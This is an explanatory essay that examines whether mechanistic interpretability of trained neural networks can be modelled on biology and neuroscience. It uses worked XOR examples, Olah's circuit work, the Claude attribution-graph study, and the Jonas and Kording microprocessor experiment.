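# Biology and neuroscience as models for a science of trained neural networks

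## Trained networks, brains and what it means to understand them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many small arithmetic steps, each governed by adjustable numbers. In a trained network, an automatic training procedure, rather than a designer, sets these numbers. The network's builders can print out every number and still be unable to explain how it arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact, and they often call their work a biology or a neuroscience of networks. Biology and neuroscience have long studied systems that nobody designed, so the comparison can be tested against their record. Testing it requires some vocabulary from these sciences and from network research, and some idea of what counts as understanding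 a network.

### Artificial neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total z through a simple non-linear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simplest of these functions and perhaps the most common. It is defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so positive totals pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, or activity. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activities of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

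Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the process many times. No one chooses the individual weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

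A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), "all" should get a high probability after "so long and thanks for", and "of" should get a low one. To write text, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Large language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which keeps a list of numbers for each token and adds to those numbers at every layer. Attention steps move information between tokens by taking weighted averages, with weights that depend on the text. Feedforward steps, built from ordinary artificial neurons, process each token's list separately. The weights and biases learned in training are the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and the largest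 models have many trillions.

### Biological neurons and how experimenters describe them

A biological neuron is a living cell that receives signals at synapses, junctions where the activity of one cell raises or lowers the voltage of another. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down its output fibre to further synapses. One cell's spikes all look much alike, so experimenters mostly count them. The firing rate corresponds roughly to an artificial neuron's activity, and the strength of a synapse to a weight, though real cells also differ in shape, chemistry and timing. Jurafsky and Martin trace the name "neural" to a simplified model of the biological neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, and add that modern language processing no longer draws on that biology.

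To find out what a cell responds to, an experimenter records its spikes while changing the stimulus. The cell's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that changes its activity. A tuning curve plots its response against one property of the stimulus. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used receptive fields to sort cells in the visual cortex into types. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) describes the receptive fields of their "simple cells" as divided into parallel strips, some excitatory and some inhibitory, whose layout roughly predicts the cell's response to a pattern. If the experimenter rotates a bar of light in such a cell's receptive field, the tuning curve peaks at one angle and falls on either side.

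Another standard experiment is the lesion, in which researchers remove or silence a component and see what changes. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. Anatomists try to draw up a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections in a nervous system or part of one. A trained network's list of weights is already a complete connectome, including the exact strength of every connection. Researchers who have the network can also record all of its activity without error, rerun the same input as often as needed, and undo any lesion, which is more access than any neuroscientist has had to a brain.

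### A network small enough to work by hand

Total access still leaves room for mistakes, even in a network with two hidden neurons. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The output y is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it, because a single unit divides the plane of inputs with one straight line, and no line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Jurafsky and Martin's version of this two-neuron solution, which follows an earlier textbook, also applies a ReLU to the output, but this doesn't change the result in any of the four cases.

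| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 subtracts to cancel the count when it reaches two. The network then outputs 0, as it does when no inputs are on, so it has no output that means "both". But to an experimenter recording from h2, the neuron would look like a detector for "both inputs", because its tuning curve reads 0, 0, 1 as the number of inputs that are on rises from zero to two. A lesion would seem to confirm that label, since deleting h2 spoils only the case in which both inputs are on.

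The label "both inputs" correctly describes what excites h2 but not its role in the network. That role depends on the outgoing weight of −2, which neither the recording nor the lesion measured. If the output read only h2, with a weight of +1, the same neuron with the same tuning would belong to a network that computes "both inputs are on". In a network this small, anyone can read all nine weights and biases and spot the error. The worry is about systems too large to read that way, such as the microprocessor on which two researchers later tried the methods of neuroscience.

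In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) met the same problem in a network they had trained to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of certain cells in the visual cortex. Most neuroscientists took those cells for detectors of edges or bars, and nobody had connected them with shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a receptive field alone is a poor guide to a neuron's function, and proposed also looking at the neuron's "projective field", meaning its connections to neurons at later stages. For h2, the projective field is its outgoing weight of −2.

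### Features, circuits and superposition

Single neurons may also be the wrong parts to look at. Interpretability researchers more often speak of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as directions in its internal activity. The activities of n neurons define a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature moves that point in a particular direction, often by changing many neurons at once. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give the example of a curve detector in a vision model. They call features linked by weights a circuit, which they define as the smallest part of the network that performs a given task.

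Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a researcher can't list a network's features just by going through its neurons. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these neurons. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

A small calculation shows how that could work. Two neurons carry three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the products, and apply a ReLU. When one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two come to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. So the neurons can carry all three features without confusion, as long as only one appears at a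 time. When two appear together at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Packing features this way therefore causes little error overall if they seldom coincide. Both neurons are polysemantic, because each takes part in at least two features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It converts the model's activities into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activities by adding up one learned direction, or feature, for each non-zero number. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many non-zero numbers. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would recover the three directions. However, the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and how heavily to penalise non-zero numbers, and a good reconstruction does not by itself prove that the model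 computes with those directions.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that neuroscience lacked theory, which he considered more basic than data. Marr wrote in 1976 that physiologists had learned a lot about single neurons but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". Columbia University's *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory for Understanding*, a teaching text on this idea, argues that even if scientists knew every molecule in the brain and had recorded every cell, they would still need a theory of how the signals together solve a problem.

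Marr's remedy was to separate levels of description, now usually given as three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the computational level as the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level as the representations and procedure that approximate this solution, and the implementation level as the physical realisation of both. Marr's favourite illustrations came from machines. A cash register adds prices, and addition suits shopping because the order of the items should not change the bill. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is a single computation that several procedures can carry out. An engineer with fast digital memory would choose a different procedure from one with a laser and photographic plates.

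The levels are easy to tell apart in the two-neuron network. It computes whether exactly one input is on, which is the function needed for a stairwell light with a switch on each floor. Its algorithm is to count the inputs that are on and then cancel a count of two. Its implementation is nine numbers and whatever chip multiplies them. A different algorithm does the same computation by adding g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Each hidden neuron then responds when one particular input is on alone, so deleting g2 makes the output wrong only for (0, 1). A researcher who knew only what the two networks compute could not have predicted that the lesions would have different results.

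The number of levels is partly a matter of taste. Marr's 1976 paper had four, separating mechanisms such as adders and memories from components such as transistors and neurons, and Marr and Poggio kept all four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, calls any complete list arbitrary but proposes adding learning and evolution. His reason, which applies directly to trained networks, is that an engineer who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. In a remark printed with the note, Joel Leibo doubts that anyone could give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning. His doubt seems right for trained networks, because their training procedures are often public while the algorithms they learn remain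 obscure.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call it a trivial use of the levels to treat a trained network's own arithmetic as its algorithm, because this leaves out what the network's activities represent. Ku and colleagues place neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, so on their account a researcher who has found a circuit still has to work out the algorithm it carries out.

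### Four standards of understanding

Researchers who say that they understand a network may have any of several achievements in mind, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The most common test is prediction, which neuroscientists often measure as explained variance, the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that a model predicts, usually after removing noise. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more strictly. They require using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. The description "exactly one input is on" predicts all four rows of the table, but not what a network does on other inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network gives 1 while its rival with g1 and g2 gives 0. A better description of the counting network is that y rises with the sum of the inputs until the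 sum reaches 1, then falls.

Researchers can also predict a network's behaviour well without examining its internals. Ku and colleagues describe tests of GPT-4, a 2023 language model, that were based only on its training objective. The experimenters reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer appears often in text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, a rarer number in writing. The result matched the prediction but did not show how GPT-4 counts.

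Explaining what each part does is a separate task, and the evidence may fit more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every sub-network. They found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the recorded activities. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

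These toy networks have far more capacity than the task needs, which probably explains part of why they have so many interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network they trained on handwritten zeros and ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

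Intervention is a stricter test than recording because it checks whether a supposed part has the effects attributed to it. One version pairs a candidate algorithm with the network, changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change to the network's activity, and compares the outputs. This test did not single out one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. An intervention can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. Deleting h2 from the counting network and treating any output above 0.5 as "on" produces a working detector for "at least one input". An engineer could build this detector while wrongly believing that h2 detected "both inputs".

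The last standard is that a description should be shorter than the system it describes. A full copy of a network predicts it perfectly and supports every intervention, but nobody would call it an explanation. "Exactly one input is on" is usefully shorter than nine numbers, but it achieves this by omitting the behaviour at 0.5. It is an empirical question whether a model with 405 billion parameters has a description that is both short and accurate. Méloux and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability assumes an algorithm simpler than the network can explain the behaviour of interest. In their experiments, simplicity was also not enough to single out one explanation.

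Some philosophers of science would accept having several explanations for the same behaviour. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues allow that researchers could take the same attitude to networks and ask only that an explanation predict behaviour or help control it. This is harder to accept when the goal is to learn whether a model would behave differently in untested conditions, because explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far can differ there, as the two XOR networks do at 0.5.

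Full understanding, in the demanding sense, is an account of a whole system that predicts its behaviour in new conditions, describes what each part does, and would let someone rebuild or deliberately alter the system. The counting network meets that standard once the account includes the −2. For trained networks in general, Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the field still had considerable work to do before making satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

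## Why researchers call interpretability biology or neuroscience

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network as a cell biologist or neuroscientist might. They asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours following individual neurons and the connections between them. The team, all at the AI company OpenAI, mainly studied InceptionV1, a network trained to recognise what is in a photograph. Most interpretability researchers at the time were instead looking for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour.

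### Cells and microscopes

Olah and colleagues write that the microscope gave biologists a new object to study, the cell, and a new science of cells, and that X-ray crystallography later did the same for DNA. They suspected that new pictures of what excites each artificial neuron might begin a similar but more modest change. Their historical examples are all successes, though, so they provide little evidence of how often closer observation leads to such a change.

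Olah and colleagues modelled their own theory on one of the earliest versions of cell theory, which Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both an individual and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims. The last is badly wrong, since cells come from other cells. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating strong claims even at the risk of such an error, and offered three about networks:

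- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activity.
- Weights connect features into circuits.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they call universality.

They added that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They meant all these claims partly as fact and partly as advice about how to look at networks. This makes the claims harder to refute, because the advice can stay useful even if the factual claim behind it turns out to be false.

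The comparison with cells depends most on universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine that every species had cells with entirely different proteins and internal parts. Biologists might then give up on studying cells in general and study only a few important species. If universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope they stop changing every year. In 2020 the evidence for universality was anecdotal and consisted of a couple of simple visual features found in several image networks.

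The evidence for features was much more detailed. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 appeared to detect curves, each at its own angle, and Olah and colleagues checked this in seven ways. They had a program adjust an image until it strongly excited one of these neurons, and the image filled with curves. The photographs and the artificial drawings that excited the neuron both contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron's activity faded and the activity of the neuron for the next angle rose. The incoming weights also fit this interpretation, since earlier curve detectors excited the neuron if they responded to a similar angle and inhibited it if they responded to the opposite one. Its outputs went to neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much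 like the original.

Several of these tests come directly from visual neuroscience. The tests that use the weights go further than most neuroscientists can, and they guard against the mistake that is easy to make about h2 in the two-neuron XOR network. The rebuilt circuit meets part of the standard for full understanding, but only for one small family of neurons. Even for those neurons, Olah and colleagues could not explain many of the smaller weights or rule out that some rare stimulus also excites the neurons.

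Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately. InceptionV1 also had a dedicated car detector, which responded to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature was spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this spreading of a feature superposition, and named polysemantic neurons as a major challenge to their programme.

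### The argument for a natural science

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn distinguished sciences whose members share a paradigm, meaning an agreed set of objects, methods and standards, from those that lack one. Olah and colleagues put interpretability in the second group. Researchers trained in machine learning wanted benchmarks to compare interpretability methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted to test the methods on users. Both approaches tend to measure whether a method is useful, without directly checking whether researchers' claims about a network are true.

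Olah and colleagues suggested adopting the standards of natural science instead, studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could refute. This is very hard for a whole network, but circuits are small enough to make it feasible. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. In the XOR network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, changing the −2 to −1 should raise the output from 0 to 1 when both inputs are on and leave it unchanged in the other three cases, so that the network now computes "at least one input is on". Labelling h2 a detector for "both inputs" would not be enough to make that prediction.

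Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour limits scope, because researchers can predict little about what a model will do from a true statement about a dozen features. They thought that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Much of the programme depends on that step, and in 2020 nobody had carried it out for a large model. It could fail if there are too many circuits or if they interact too much to be treated separately.

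They also answered critics who found the work too qualitative to be scientific. Microscopes languished for about fifty years, they wrote, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative, yet it changed biology. This is a fair reply to the view that science has to begin with measurements, but it can't show that the drawings in a particular new field are accurate. Schwann had far better microscopes than Hooke and was still wrong about where cells come from.

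### Olah's analogies, pair by pair

A year later, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) listed further parallels. Olah called it a rough note and said he might not stand by it on reflection. He had once thought the link to neuroscience superficial, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He also warned that the two fields differ, not least because interpretability researchers have all the weights.

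Anatomy was the broadest comparison. Olah described training as a kind of alien evolution and interpretability researchers as early anatomists making the first dissections. Distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers might correspond to tissues, specialised parts of a network to brain regions or organs, and features and circuits to the smallest veins. If this is right, dissecting many networks should produce a comparative anatomy, and dissecting one at successive stages of training should produce a developmental anatomy. Olah made the comparison tentatively. He put a question mark after the equation of weights with a body, admitted to stretching the comparison with organs, and said the field still lacked its organising principles.

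Polysemantic neurons reminded Olah of pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects. If the analogy holds, silencing one neuron should disturb several unrelated behaviours, much as one mutation can cause unrelated symptoms. Olah gave the comparison two sentences, hoping that one field might learn something from the other, and mentioned no weakness. One weakness is that pleiotropy concerns what a gene does, while researchers have usually identified polysemantic neurons by what excites them, which can differ from what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Cammarata, one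 of the six who wrote *Zoom In*, goes further in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition.

Olah compared universality to convergent evolution, in which unrelated organisms arrive at the same solution, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. On this view, separately trained networks should develop the same features because training repeatedly finds the same good solutions. Olah recognised that the familiar biological examples don't quite support this, because they concern abilities. Two networks that both recognise dogs are like two animals that both echolocate. The shared ability isn't surprising and reveals little about how either network works internally. Sharing a feature is more like evolving the same chemical twice, and sharing a whole circuit would be like the same mutation arising independently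 several times. A claim that networks share a circuit therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim that they share an ability.

The most practical of the analogies is with circuit motifs. Genes switch each other on and off, and biologists who study these networks of genes look for motifs, small patterns of connection that recur. Understanding one motif helps wherever it appears. The same should hold in trained networks. Olah's example was that many circuits in the early layers of an image network are rotated copies of each other, and recognising this can make them as much as 50 times simpler to describe. He also found a close match to the toggle switch, a motif in which two genes suppress each other. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for those that face right, and the two inhibit each other once per layer, whereas genes do so in a loop over time.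 Biologists' standard methods for finding motifs assume that most possible connections are absent, but in a trained network most are present, so researchers can't use those methods unchanged.

The plainest mismatch Olah recorded between biology and neural networks is in symmetry. Image networks often reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, a little as a segmented animal repeats the same body part. Body segments evolved, but engineers usually build the reuse of weights into the network. The idea that nobody designed these systems therefore needs qualifying, since people choose how the weights are laid out.

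Olah also wondered whether features compete during training as genes or species do. Several neurons might start to detect the same thing early on, until one does it best and the others move to different tasks. He had low confidence in this, but the idea was still in use in late 2026. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with a similar picture of circuits as units of selection, but came to think that it takes for granted the hard part, which is defining what counts as a circuit. Researchers need to know that before they ask which circuits survive.

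Olah found no good analogy for the way larger image networks sometimes split a feature from smaller networks into several finer ones. He tried comparing this to a family tree of species, to bigger ecosystems with more niches, and to the duplication of a whole genome, but found something wrong with each.

### A language model as an organism

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They begin their case for the word "biology" by comparing training to evolution. Evolution has produced intricate organisms from simple principles, and the mechanisms that simple training algorithms produce also appear to be complex. This parallel is only a weak reason to expect that models have the same kind of complexity as organisms, or that the same tools will work on both.

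Lindsey and colleagues repeated the comparison between features and cells as a hypothesis, but warned against taking it too literally. Biologists can say what a cell is, whereas the notion of a feature, they wrote, "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. This difference matters because a researcher who switches tools may get a different list of features for the same model.

They likened their main product, the attribution graph, to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how to make one. Because most of Claude's neurons are polysemantic, the researchers first trained a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million features for the neurons, with few active at any moment. For each prompt, they copied Claude's attention weights into the replacement model and added correction terms for whatever the features did not reproduce. They then calculated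 how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output, discarded the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

The term "wiring diagram" overstates what an attribution graph shows. A connectome, like Claude's list of weights, records connections that exist whatever the system is doing. An attribution graph covers one prompt and shows only the influences that mattered there. It also describes the stand-in model, not Claude itself, so Lindsey and colleagues used it as a source of hypotheses, which they tested by intervening in Claude.

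Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes correctly with "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excited features that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

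To test the two-step route, the researchers inhibited each group of features by pushing its activity below zero. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features directly, Claude no longer answered with a capital.

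The swap test is more demanding. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. They made other substitutions too, and some that used places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

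Replacing the features gives better evidence than a recording or a lesion would. If the Texas features were active whenever Texas came up but played some other role in the answer, replacing them with California's should not have produced California's capital. Lindsey and colleagues also settled on their labels and groups for the features before measuring any effects. They relied most on changes in Claude's answers, because their method guarantees some of the effects of one feature on another. The experiment shows that a two-step route exists and matters for this prompt, but the direct link suggests that it isn't the only route.

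Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that the direct and indirect routes together form a coherent feedforward loop, a motif known from gene networks in which one part promotes another both directly and through an intermediate. The form does match, but many such loops could arise by chance in a network as densely connected as a language model, so finding one is only weak evidence that language models and gene networks are organised alike.

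Another case supports the exploratory style that these researchers share with descriptive biologists. They expected Claude to improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". If they had only tested their original guess, they would have examined the end of the second line and missed the planning. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

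The researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this share was difficult to quantify precisely. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers' most consistent finding was the model's complexity, since even a simple response seemed to need an overwhelmingly large graph to describe it faithfully. They expected later researchers to replace their method, and they warned that a safety audit based on it would very probably miss important computations.

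They still thought case studies were the best way to judge such a method, just as we judge a microscope by the discoveries made with it. This argument works if other people can confirm the discoveries by other means. The swap test partly confirms the Dallas finding, but most of what happens inside Claude has had no comparable check.

### Three claims in one comparison

Journalists soon took up the language. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compared the work to gardening and quoted the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who said that a gardener can raise a tomato plant from seed without knowing how it works. In 2026 MIT Technology Review introduced interpretability researchers as "new biologists". Jeffrey's report on that article, *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, relays the view of Joshua Batson, one of the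 researchers behind the 2025 Claude study, that models are grown rather than built. By then people also used the label more loosely. Jeffrey's examples include reading the notes a model writes while it works on a problem, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

People who use this language may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

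One claim is about the object of study, that trained networks resemble organisms or brains. In its modest form, this means only that an automatic process produced intricate mechanisms that nobody specified, which few would dispute. There is plenty of disagreement about the stronger form, which holds that the parts correspond, so that features are something like cells and the same ones recur from network to network, perhaps even in brains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The way to settle this is to compare the insides of many networks with each other and with brains.

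Another claim, about method, is that researchers can learn how a network works by recording, dissecting and silencing its parts, and by making small claims that experiments could refute. This doesn't require the network to resemble a living thing. A neuroscientist can try lesions on a microprocessor, even though engineers designed every part of it. A close resemblance to brains wouldn't guarantee that the methods work, because they may not work well enough on brains either. The best test is to try them on systems whose workings are known.

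The remaining claim, about the pace of progress, is usually the least explicit. Olah and colleagues asked for patience by pointing to the microscope's fifty years of slow progress, and Lindsey and colleagues argued that descriptive work has often come before conceptual breakthroughs in biology. Both groups, writing five years apart, described interpretability as a field without a paradigm. Cammarata is now much more hopeful, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The history of the cell can support either patience or optimism. The microscope became a standard instrument once Hooke had published his drawings, but more than 170 years passed between the first picture of a cell and Schwann's theory of what cells are.

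## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods for analysing neural data to a 1970s computer chip, an idea that came from an essay about a broken radio. They found plenty of structure, some of it surprisingly like the structure in brain recordings, but little of what an electrical engineering student knows about the chip. They could check their results because engineers know how the chip works, whereas nobody has the correct explanation of a brain.

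### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and a more experienced colleague had warned him that fields reach a stage where more facts bring less understanding. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he looked for the reason by imagining how biologists would try to repair a transistor radio, a problem with a known solution. The radio had about a hundred parts, about as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

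The imagined biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts into families by colour and shape. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and study the ones that malfunction. One researcher finds that the music stops when a certain wire is missing, and follows the wire to a long, extendable metal object, which biologists name the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere shows that some radios play without it and need a graphite object instead, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs, and they name the switch the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

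The objects seem to be two aerials and a switch for choosing between them. Every experimental result in the story is correct, but the biologists have no concept of an aerial, so they can only rank the parts by importance. They can repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because that part looks different from the same part in a working radio. If several parts are out of tune, they can't repair it, because the fault doesn't show in how the parts look or how they are connected.

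Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use. Their typical diagram puts a favourite protein in the middle and joins it to everything else with two-way arrows, and hardly anyone can calculate anything from it. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the key value of each component. Any engineer can read it, recognise a familiar module such as an amplifier in an unfamiliar device, and work out what the device will do.

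Some biologists thought cells were too complex for engineers' methods. Lazebnik replied that an approach which struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better with a complex one. The microprocessor study relies on the same inference, which is open to doubt because a method can suit one kind of system and not another, as a stethoscope is useful for examining a patient but not a radio.

The essay was a satire, and nobody carried out its experiments. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story, in which researchers measure voltages on a computer's circuit board, photograph the heat from its parts, and test a hundred machines with hammer damage. They compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers and learn to diagnose that fault in other machines, but they still have no idea how a computer works. Jonas and Kording carried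 out a real experiment of this kind.

### The chip and its three games

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem behind the study. Neuroscientists need the right data to test their analysis methods, but they need tested methods to tell which data are right. A chip avoids this problem because its designers know how it works independently of the methods being tested, so their knowledge can serve as ground truth for checking those methods.

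The chip was the MOS 6502, which came out in 1975 and ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran Atari's home games console. Jonas and Kording count 3,510 transistors on the chip. A transistor is a tiny switch that lets one electrical signal control another. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced how every transistor connects to the rest. The group also inferred 1,018 transistors of a simpler kind, which Jonas and Kording's count leaves out. Programmers used this wiring list to build a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

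Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's behaviours: *Space Invaders* (1978), *Donkey Kong* (1981) and *Pitfall* (1981). They simulated ten seconds of each, which gave more than 250 frames of video per game. The recordings show the games starting up and running without a player, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

Engineers already have a complete explanation of the chip. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Registers hold the numbers in use, one byte each. An arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them, and a clock signal keeps all the parts in step. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits and a carry, and returns a sum digit and a new carry. When the incoming carry is zero,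 the sum digit is the exclusive or of the two input digits, the same function that the two-neuron network computed.

The games are not part of this explanation, because each game is a list of instructions in memory and all three use the same adders and registers. Jonas and Kording hoped that a good method would lead towards the hierarchy of modules, gates and transistors, and they judged each method by how far it did so.

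### Reading the wiring and breaking the parts

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes. It used the connections and distances between the transistors around three of the registers to group transistors that connected in similar ways. It separated out the transistors that store a digit from one clock tick to the next, two groups that mostly turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

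These groups are real, and an engineer would recognise them. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" reflect both each transistor's immediate connections and its place in a larger layout. Nothing in the output indicates that the chip runs instructions or what the registers are for. Researchers could still use the complete wiring list, the chip's connectome, to simulate its behaviour because they know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but this did not explain the behaviour.

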